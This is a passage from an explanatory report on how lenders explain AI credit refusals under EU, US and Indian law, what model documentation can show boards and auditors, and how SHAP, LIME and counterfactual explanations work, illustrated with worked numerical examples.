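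A transitional rule could delay the right to an explanation much further. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, the Act applies to high-risk systems in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A lender that launches its neural network in 2026 and never significantly changes the design might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. It would still owe one under the GDPR if the decision is fully automated.

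### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a creditor to give specific reasons when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The creditor can either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A letter that cites only the creditor's internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score is not specific enough.

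The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, requires in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment looks obscure, such as the age of the applicant's car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. However, the creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at the address too briefly.

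The interpretation also describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. Both find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who reached the pass mark or came in slightly above it, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the lender still used an additive scorecard, and the figures were these:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
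|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 30 |

The applicant lost most on existing debt when compared with people who just passed (25 points, against 15 for time in the job), but most on time in the job when compared with all applicants (20 points, against 15 for existing debt). The lender can legally give either answer. With three features it would probably mention both, but with twenty features and room for four reasons, the two comparisons could produce noticeably different letters about the same refusal.

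Both methods assume that each feature has its own points, which is true of a scorecard but not of a neural network. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. A lender using a neural network would therefore need a post-hoc method that estimates each feature's share of the score, and some reason to believe the estimates.

If a lender uses both a scoring model and a loan officer, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring model but is rejected by a loan officer should receive the officer's reasons. If the score falls into a grey area and an officer refuses the loan, the letter must include reasons from both stages.

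### What the withdrawal of the CFPB's circulars changed

The CFPB used to have two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that creditors could not use an algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own methods was no defence. An endnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so creditors must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that creditors using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons did not accurately reflect the decision.

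Neither circular is still in effect, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its Federal Register notice (2025) does not criticize either circular specifically. The bureau said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

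The duty is still in place. In its commentary on the sample forms, which it did not withdraw, the CFPB warns that a creditor does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". For example, a creditor that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". This commentary largely answers the question in the 2023 circular. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular also follows from the requirement that reasons be accurate, because Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models. Lenders no longer have an explicit official warning about validating post-hoc explanations. A lender might now argue that it can use an estimate it has never tested, but it would have to explain how it knows that its reasons are accurate.

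The larger change may be in enforcement, as the bureau is less likely to pursue lenders over bad letters. Applicants can still sue, however. In the National Consumer Law Center's *New NCLC Article Analyzes Impact of the CFPB’s Withdrawal*, deputy director Diane Thompson warns companies of that risk and notes that lawyers can still cite the old guidance for its reasoning. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons. The changes, which took effect in July 2026, cover discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, discouraging applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes.

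### India's main reasons

India has a shorter rule. Under the fair practices code that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, first issued in 2003, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant in writing the main reason or reasons that, in the bank's opinion, led to the rejection. The rule applies to banks that use algorithms, although it was not written with algorithms in mind.

The Indian rule is looser than the American one because it refers to the bank's opinion, while the American rule depends on the factors the system actually scored. An Indian bank that uses a neural network still has to form an opinion about why the model rejected someone, so it needs much the same estimate as an American lender. But an applicant would find it harder to prove the Indian bank wrong, because the bank could sincerely hold a mistaken opinion.

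### Which duties can a company meet without opening the model?

None of these laws outright requires a company to be able to interpret its model, but a company that can't will find some of them much easier to satisfy than others.

| Rule | What the person receives | Can the company provide it without opening the model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes for the role; the main elements may require an estimate of the reasons |
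| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | Often, since a court may accept a counterfactual |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal reasons, accurately described | Only if it can estimate the reasons reliably |
| India's fair practices code | The main reasons, in the bank's opinion | Yes, if it has an honest basis for its opinion |

The AI's role is the easiest thing to explain. The lender can tell an applicant that the model scored the application 480, that the lender normally refuses anything below 500, and that an employee reviewed the case and agreed. This information is in the lender's procedures and log. Providers can also comply with Article 13 of the AI Act mostly by writing good instructions, but a provider that doesn't know when its system fails can't describe the system's limits properly.

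Counterfactuals are harder to produce but easy to check. If the lender claims that €3,000 less debt would have changed the result, an auditor can enter the lower figure in the same version of the model and see whether it does. There is usually more than one true counterfactual, however, and a company can choose among them. Sovrano and colleagues rated common explanation methods from one to five on several properties. DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactuals, scored five for naming only features that matter and one for stability, so two nearly identical applicants could receive quite different advice. (These ratings are the researchers' judgements from the literature, and they warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.)

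The American duty is the hardest to meet with a neural network, even though the letter can consist of a few words. To write "existing debt", the lender has to know that debt was a principal reason. Rerunning the model once with a lower debt can't confirm this, because the decision might reverse even if time in the job had counted for more. A lender that operates in both Austria and the United States shouldn't assume that one letter will meet both duties. The words "existing debt" might satisfy Regulation B but tell an Austrian applicant too little about how the system used their data. A truthful counterfactual could satisfy an Austrian court but leave out a reason that an American applicant has a right to know.

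## What can documentation tell a board or an auditor?

When a lender has to justify its credit model to a director, an auditor or a court, it usually starts with its own staff's documentation. Only documentation can show why the lender built the model as it did and what it knew about the model's weaknesses before it refused any applicants. But staff may leave out an awkward test result, or may not know where the training data came from because a supplier built the model.

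### A one-page record for the lender's model

In the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, financial supervisors broadly agree that documentation should cover a model's theory, assumptions, logic, specifications and limitations. Few directors will read the full technical file for a neural network, so a summary page is useful. Here is one for our lender, with invented figures. The last column gives the question each entry helps a board answer.

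| Item | Entry for credit model 3.2, dated 1 September 2026 | Board question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Scores online applications for personal loans up to €20,000. Not for business loans or for setting interest rates. | What do we use it for, and where have we ruled it out? |
| Data sources | 212,000 loans the lender made in 2018–2023. Contains no applicants whom the lender refused. | What did it learn from, and who is missing? |
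| Design choices | Neural network with 38 features. At the same approval rate, 9% fewer defaults than the old scorecard. | Why did we accept a model that nobody can read? |
| Test results by group | Would have refused 6.2% of borrowers who in fact repaid: 11% of those under 30, 5% of those aged 30 or over. | How often is it wrong, and for whom? |
| Known limits | Unreliable for applicants with under a year of credit history. Treats a missing income as zero. | When should staff distrust it? |
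| Version history | Replaced version 3.1 after retraining on newer loans. Cut-off score still 500. | Is this the model we tested? |
| Approvals | Credit committee, 20 August 2026, on condition of a monthly check on refusals of under-30s. | Who accepted the risk, and on what terms? |

The breakdown by group is probably the most useful entry. The overall figure of 6.2% looks reasonable, but the model rejects good borrowers under 30 more than twice as often as older ones. The page doesn't show whether that difference is acceptable or lawful, but it gives directors a reason to ask what the monthly check has found, which the overall figure alone would not.

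The entry on data sources also affects how far the board can trust the test results. The lender tested the model only on applicants it had approved, because it doesn't know whether those it rejected would have repaid. The error rate among all applicants could be quite different from 6.2%.

An auditor can check the claims on the same page. She can run version 3.2 on the test loans to see whether she also gets 6.2%, then look for the committee's minutes of 20 August. She couldn't test a statement such as "the model is fair and transparent" this way. To find out whether staff carry out the monthly check, she needs records made at the time.

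### From model cards to the AI Act

AI documentation formats come partly from machine learning research. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents and collection method, and the uses to avoid. The following year, a group mostly at Google, led by Margaret Mitchell, proposed the model card, a short document on a trained model's intended use, performance and limits. It reports test results for different groups of people as well as overall. Developers later began to publish system cards, which cover a whole product, including the filters and tools around the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen such formats, including "AI nutrition facts".

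These formats began as voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes much of their content compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV, which uses the term "datasheets", lists the required contents, including the intended purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, the accuracy for particular groups, and the changes made over the system's life. Unlike our lender's page, the documentation must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, an assessment of human oversight, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. For credit scoring, these duties apply from December 2027.

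A lender that buys its model may not see this file. The provider writes it for the authorities and owes its customers only the instructions for use under Article 13. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. The first person outside the provider to read the file may therefore be a regulator who has asked for it.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the LLM that drafts the lender's letters. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a model documentation form that developers can use to comply. Some entries on the form are for companies that build products on the model, and cover information such as its acceptable uses, its types of input and output, and the general nature of its training data. Other entries, such as energy use, are for the authorities, who get them only on request. If the lender builds its own letter-writing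 tool on the LLM, it is entitled to the information meant for companies. If it buys a finished tool, the toolmaker is entitled to that information, and the lender has to ask the toolmaker for it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including the documentation it keeps, and an outside auditor can certify compliance. A certificate gives a lender's board evidence that its supplier has a process for managing AI, but a supplier with a good process can still sell a model that works badly on the lender's applicants. A second standard, ISO/IEC 12792, sets out a common vocabulary for the information that people may need about an AI system, which could help the lender and its supplier agree on what "a description of the training data" means.

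### How much AI developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure what the large developers disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. The indicators cover the resources that went into a company's main model (34), the model and its release (30), and its use afterwards (36). Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

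The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Still, some companies became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

A company choosing a model will learn more from the individual results than from the totals:

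- On the properties of training data, such as its size and mix of languages, developers earned 15% of the available points on average.
- Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Many of the companies publish a model card or technical report, but Wan and colleagues found that these generally leave out such basic facts.
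- Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them.
- None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data.

The last gap matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen without being able to handle new ones. The lender can't tell from published scores how well an LLM will summarise its customers' bank statements, so it has to test the model on a sample of those statements.

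The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is good. High scores do suggest that secrecy is largely a choice. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. But IBM may have less to protect than the developers of the largest models. It put the cost of building one of its models at $10 million, and those developers may fear that disclosure would help their competitors.

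Agents have even less documentation. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using 45 fields for each. Eight of those fields concerned safety, and they found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The gaps were largest for the platforms that businesses use to automate their work, which our lender would be more likely to buy than chat products. For these platforms, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

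Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. An LLM that is harmless when it drafts a letter could do damage if it can also send the letter and close the customer's account.

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers described their agents' capabilities in detail but said little about safety. Neither study rules out that the missing documents exist, since developers may share more with customers in confidence. But when Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the 2025 entries, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

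### What companies know about systems they buy

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 46% of firms only partly understood their AI, while 34% claimed complete understanding. Yet 84% of firms using AI had made someone accountable for their AI framework, so some of those people must have been responsible for systems that their firms only partly understood.

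Third parties supplied a third of the AI uses in that survey, up from 17% in 2022. Three companies accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. This concentration probably makes it harder for a small lender to insist on better documentation.

A newer edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that adoption has reached 86%, up from 75% in 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties now supply more than half of firms' most important systems. The Bank's breakdown of uses by importance suggests that the share was about a third in 2024, though the two surveys may have counted differently.

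In the new survey, only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% said they rely mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they assessed themselves. The 24% can't be compared with the 34% from 2024, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI, including what it had built in-house. But if four in five firms rely mainly on what suppliers tell them, the quality of suppliers' documentation limits what most boards can know.

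### What contracts and outside checks can recover

Supervisors generally hold the buyer responsible. In *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) found that some jurisdictions had begun to oversee large technology suppliers directly, but most still relied on financial firms to manage the risk.

Supervisors disagree about what a firm should do when it can't see inside a model it has bought. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared the guidelines in force in September 2025. In the United States, a bank could rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. Japan's regulator accepted that a firm might have to validate a model using the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates was much stricter and did not allow a firm to consider a third-party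 model fit for purpose if the firm did not fully understand it. The same product with the same documentation could therefore be acceptable in the United States but not in the United Arab Emirates.

Our lender could fill in much of its one-page record without the supplier's help. It decides the purpose and the approvals itself. It can also produce the test results, by running the bought model on its own past loans and counting the errors for each group, which doesn't require access to the weights. The tests may reveal some of the model's limits too. The data sources and the reasons for design choices are another matter, because only the supplier knows them. A useful contract would therefore oblige the supplier to:

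- describe the training data and the main design choices, in confidence if necessary;
- disclose known failures, including those that other customers have reported;
- give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version available while the lender tests the new one;
- let an independent specialist examine the model and its documentation.

The supplier may refuse to provide information, or may not have it. HubSpot sells a platform on which businesses build their own agents, and Staufer and colleagues found that the platform supported only OpenAI's models. HubSpot can document the platform, but it can't fully explain to its customers how OpenAI trained the models. A lender that built an agent on the platform would need that information from OpenAI, with which it had no contract.

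An independent specialist can sometimes get round the secrecy by examining confidential material and giving the lender only an opinion. However, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that suppliers may be reluctant to explain a proprietary model even to an independent validator. The board should find out what any outside check covered. HubSpot, for example, hired a firm to try to break into its product, but published neither the method nor the results. Such a test can reveal security holes, but not whether an agent makes sensible decisions. A board may also receive compliance certificates without any test results. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents came with some documented compliance standard, such as an information security certificate, but there was no public information about third-party safety testing for 23 of the 30.

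### One refusal, and a record that goes out of date

The lender's page lists, as a known limit, that the model treats a missing income as zero. An applicant or employee who read the page would know that this mistake was possible, but the page can't show that it happened to the refused applicant whose income reached the model as zero.

Even when the data is correct, documentation cannot explain an individual refusal. Suppose the lender refuses two people on the same day, one because of heavy debts and the other because of a short job history. The same page of documentation applies to both, so it doesn't show why each was refused. A 26-year-old also cannot work out from the 11% error rate whether she is one of the good borrowers the model wrongly refuses, because that rate describes a group. She needs an explanation of her own score.

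Documentation also goes out of date, sometimes without anyone touching the model. In the lender's test, borrowers under 30 made up a fifth of those who repaid, which is how error rates of 11% and 5% produced an average of 6.2%. Suppose the lender then advertises to students, and the share of under-30s among good borrowers rises to two-fifths. Even if the rate for each age group stays the same, the average becomes 7.4%:

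*0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 5% = 7.4%*

Raising the cut-off score from 500 to 520 would also leave the model unchanged, but the lender would refuse more people and every error rate on the page would need recalculating.

Some supervisors require firms to follow a set procedure when they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found it unclear what counts as a change when the model is an AI system. The problem is hardest with models that update themselves as new data arrives. Such models accounted for only 2% of AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey of UK finance.

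An LLM from an outside supplier can change without the lender doing anything. All 13 developers in the transparency index publish a log of changes, but Wan and colleagues found that six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. Customers of those companies may struggle to confirm that they are still using the version they tested.

The lender can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which events require a new test and a new page. The list should include retraining, a different cut-off, a new source of data, a new type of customer and any notice of change from the supplier. An auditor can then compare the version number on the page with the one in the system's log, and check whether any of those events has happened since 1 September.

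## How do post-hoc explanations of a single decision work?

A lender can infer why a refused applicant got her score by running the model repeatedly with different inputs and comparing the outputs. The applicant can't find the reasons in the lender's documentation or a neural network's weights. The usual methods for inferring them are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. These often give different explanations of the same refusal, and all of them can be correct, because each method is designed for a slightly different question.

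### A model small enough to print

Suppose the lender's model used only two features and produced risk points, so that a higher number is worse (unlike the credit scores in earlier examples). The lender declines anyone with more than 40 points. These are all the scores the model can give:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 10 | 30 |
| Low income | 20 | 70 |

Our applicant has a low income and high debt. She gets 70 points, and the lender declines her.

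Compared with the best case, low income alone adds 10 points and high debt alone adds 20, but the two together add 60. Specialists call the extra 30 points an interaction. These points belong to neither feature alone, so a method that reports one number per feature has to divide them between the two. The same arithmetic applies to a network with dozens of features, but such a network needs a special method because it has far too many combinations to print in a table, as we can with these four numbers.

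### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contribute more in some combinations than in others. Researchers later applied the rule to models, treating features as the players. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that six existing explanation methods had the same additive form and proposed SHAP as a common measure for them.

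The method needs a reference to compare the applicant with. Take the person with normal income and low debt, who gets 10 points, and switch the features to our applicant's values one at a time:

- If income changes first, the score rises from 10 to 20, and then debt takes it to 70. Income added 10 points and debt added 50.
- If debt changes first, the score rises from 10 to 30, and then income takes it to 70. Debt added 20 points and income added 40.

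A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all possible orders of adding the features. Income gets (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and debt gets (50 + 20) / 2 = 35. The two values sum to 60, the gap between the reference and the applicant.

For any number of features, the formula is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

where

- *φᵢ* is the Shapley value of feature *i*;
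- *n* is the number of features;
- *S* is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, and Σ adds up the results for every such set, including the empty one;
- *|S|* is the number of features in *S*;
- the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1;
- *v(S)* is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others are "absent", which here means that they have the reference person's values;
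- *v(S ∪ {i})* is the score when feature *i* also has the applicant's value.

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. The second is what *i* adds to those features. With two features the fraction is always a half, so income gets ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 30) = 25, as before.

Lundberg and Lee argue for dividing the points this way by proving that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The values must add up to the score, and an absent feature must get nothing. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's value must not fall. But the proof applies only after someone has decided what "absent" means, and that decision can change the values completely.

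### Compared with whom?

Suppose the lender compares our applicant with someone who has a normal income but high debt, and who gets 30 points. The two differ only in income, so income gets all 40 points of the difference and debt gets none. Debt was the main reason for the refusal when the lender used the 10-point reference, but it isn't a reason at all with this one, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

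Both results are correct. One explains why she scored worse than an applicant with no problems, and the other why she scored worse than other people with high debt. American lenders make a similar choice when they decide whether to compare a scorecard applicant with people who just passed or with all applicants. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model whose features are treated as independent, a SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. On an additive scorecard, SHAP therefore gives the same shortfalls as the points table American lenders use.

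Lenders often use a whole group as the reference and average the results. If everyone in the group has a normal income and a fifth have high debt, income and debt each get 28 points. If more than a fifth have high debt, income ranks first. An auditor who receives a list of SHAP values should therefore also ask for the reference group.

### What "absent" means when features are correlated

Most models can't run with a blank field, so the software has to fill in the missing features, commonly in one of two ways. Lundberg and Lee define *v(S)* as the average score among people who share the applicant's values for the features in *S*. That average is hard to estimate, so they also describe a shortcut that draws the missing values from the whole reference group, as if the features were independent. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls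 this the interventional version and describes it as widely used.

If features are independent, the two versions agree. But suppose the lender also records whether people rent their homes, and the model ignores this. Everyone in the reference group has a low income. Half are tenants with high debt, who get 70 points, and half are homeowners with low debt, who get 20, so the average is 45. Our applicant is a tenant with high debt. Her score is 25 points above that average, and SHAP has to divide those 25 points among the features.

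| | Points for high debt | Points for being a tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Average over similar people | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Features treated as independent | 25 | 0 |

In the top row, tenancy gets half the points because knowing that someone is a tenant is enough to predict their debt, and so their score. But a letter that gave tenancy as a reason would cite a factor the model never used. Treating features as independent therefore seems safer for a lender that has to state the factors it scored. An analyst looking for indirect discrimination might prefer the method in the top row, since it shows which features are closely tied to the outcome.

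When the software treats features as independent, it runs the model on combinations that don't occur, such as an applicant's age of 19 with someone else's 25 years of credit history. The model wasn't trained on anyone like that, so its score may be meaningless, but the software still includes it in the average.

### Too many combinations

Calculating the formula exactly requires the score for every possible set of features. Each feature is either in the set or not, so *n* features make 2ⁿ sets. Our example needs four evaluations. The full credit model in the lender's documentation has 38 features, so it needs about 275 billion. At a million evaluations a second, the calculation for one applicant would take more than three days, and averaging over a reference group of 100 people would take most of a year.

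Lenders instead use approximations, the simplest of which is to try a random sample of the orders. With 38 features and one reference person, a thousand orders take about 39,000 evaluations. A second run with different orders will give slightly different values.

Other shortcuts depend on the type of model. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast for every model. It also describes Tree SHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) also lists LinearSHAP for linear models and DeepSHAP for neural networks. Tree SHAP is particularly useful in finance because gradient boosting, which usually combines many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

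### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model with a simple formula that only has to be accurate for people similar to the applicant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method, which is designed to work with any model. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits the formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the applicant, and reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

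Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

*ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G*

where

- *x* is the applicant, and *ξ(x)* is the explanation of her score;
- *f* is the lender's model;
- *g* is a simple formula that stands in for it, and *G* is the family of formulas that the software may choose from, usually linear ones;
- *argmin* means the choice of *g* that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible;
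- *πₓ* measures closeness to the applicant;
- *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* among people close to her;
- *Ω(g)* is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that *g* uses.

For linear formulas, they calculate the mismatch as

*L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)*

*z* is an altered copy of the applicant, and *z′* represents that copy as ones and zeros that show which of her values it keeps. *D* is the distance between the copy and the applicant. The width *σ* determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, and *exp* is the exponential function, so an identical copy has a weight of 1 and a very different one has a weight near 0.

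In our example the software can make three altered copies. Two differ from the applicant in one feature, and the third, with normal income and low debt, differs in both. If the width is so narrow that this distant copy has practically no weight, the formula has to match only the scores of 70, 30 and 20:

*g = −20 + 40 × (low income) + 50 × (high debt)*

Each bracket is 1 if the applicant has that problem and 0 if not. LIME therefore gives 40 points to income and 50 to debt. The formula is exact for the applicant and her two nearest neighbours, but it predicts −20 points instead of 10 for the person with normal income and low debt.

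The two numbers sum to 90, although the gap between the best case and the applicant is only 60, because the narrow fit counts the 30-point interaction in full for both features. It does so because removing either problem would remove the whole interaction. SHAP, with the 10-point reference, assigns half of the interaction to each feature.

A wider *σ* changes the result. With *D²* equal to the number of altered features and a width of 1, LIME gives about 32 points to income and 42 to debt. If every copy has the same weight, it gives 25 and 35, which match the Shapley values, but the formula then predicts 62.5 for the applicant, who scored 70. Lundberg and Lee adapted LIME into Kernel SHAP to avoid this problem. Kernel SHAP requires the formula to be exact for both the reference and the applicant, and chooses the other weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. It needs fewer evaluations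 than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

A straight-line formula may fit the model poorly even for applicants very similar to this one if the model's output changes sharply among them, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may then be no faithful explanation. They note that the software can measure how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies and show the user the result. A lender that uses LIME should keep this measurement with each explanation, since the coefficients look just as precise when the fit is poor.

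### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, the kind the CJEU suggested for D&B, names a change that would have reversed the decision instead of dividing up the points. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was denied a loan because her annual income was £30,000 and would have been offered one at £45,000.

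Our applicant has two such explanations. With a normal income she would have scored 30, and with low debt she would have scored 20. Either score would have been enough for approval, so both explanations are true and neither feature is the sole reason. Changing both features would also have led to approval, but a useful counterfactual changes as little as possible.

With more features, software has to search for the change. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered applicant *x′* that makes this expression small:

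*λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

*f(x′)* is the model's score for the altered applicant and *y′* is the score she needs for approval, so the first part measures the gap between them. The second part, *d*, measures how much the software has changed her data. The software raises the weight *λ* step by step until the altered score is close enough to the target.

Someone also has to decide how to compare a change in euros with a change in years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

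*d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ*

where *xₖ* is the applicant's value for feature *k*, *x′ₖ* is the altered value and *MADₖ* is the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the middle value. Suppose this is €4,000 for debt and two years for time in the current job. A €3,000 cut in debt then counts as 0.75 and an extra year in the job as 0.5. If either would bring approval, the software reports the extra year, even if the applicant could pay off the debt much sooner.

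Wachter and colleagues tested several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. With a plain measure of distance, the changes for one student included lowering the earlier grade average to −1.6, which is impossible. With the measure above, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed. For each Black student shown, the changes also included changing their race to white.

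That result is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result and omits the other factors the model used.

Günther and colleagues distinguish a strong counterfactual, which is the closest point with a different decision, from a weak one, which is any point with a different decision. In practice, the software can't guarantee that it has found the closest point. A lender can safely write that €3,000 less debt "would have been enough", but shouldn't write that the applicant "needed" to owe €3,000 less unless it has ruled out smaller changes.

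### What the letter would say

Each method leads to a different sentence in our applicant's refusal letter:

| Method | Sentence |
|---|---|
| SHAP, against the 10-point reference | "Compared with an applicant who has a normal income and low debt, you scored 35 points worse because of your debt and 25 because of your income." |
| SHAP, against someone with high debt | "Compared with an applicant who also has high debt, you scored 40 points worse because of your income." |
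| LIME, narrow fit | "For applicants very similar to you, high debt adds about 50 points and low income about 40." |
| Counterfactual | "We would have approved your application if your debt had been low, or if your income had been normal, with everything else unchanged." |

A shorter letter might drop the comparison from the SHAP sentences, which would make them misleading. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a model sentence from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Our lender could similarly write that debt had a 58% impact and income 42%, or, with the other reference, that income had a 100% impact. The applicant could not know that the figures depended on a comparison.

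SHAP values also don't tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender had a second model:

| Applicant | Our model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income, low debt | 10 | 10 |
| Low income only | 20 | 50 |
| High debt only | 30 | 60 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

Both models give our applicant 25 points for income and 35 for debt relative to the 10-point reference, so she would receive the same SHAP explanation from either. Paying off her debt would have been enough for approval under our model, but the lender would still have refused her under the second because her low income alone takes her over 40 points.

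Günther and colleagues prove a more general result. If a reader knows only that a model is a decision tree, its SHAP values for one person don't narrow down how it would classify other people, but they do if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals similarly become informative when the reader knows a limit on how fast the score can change. The lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by adding what it knows about the model's stability.

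All of these sentences describe how the model's score depends on its inputs, not what causes things in the world. When the lender writes that high debt added 35 points, it isn't claiming that debt makes people default, or that this applicant would have defaulted. A model can also rely on irrelevant inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either topic. The explanation was useful because it revealed that the model was bad.

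For the same reason, a counterfactual isn't reliable advice. Wachter and colleagues deliberately use no causal knowledge and treat the features as independent, but in practice they often aren't. An applicant who changes employer to earn more also resets her time in the current job, and under the full model she might lose as many points as she gains. The words "with everything else unchanged" are therefore an important part of a counterfactual explanation.

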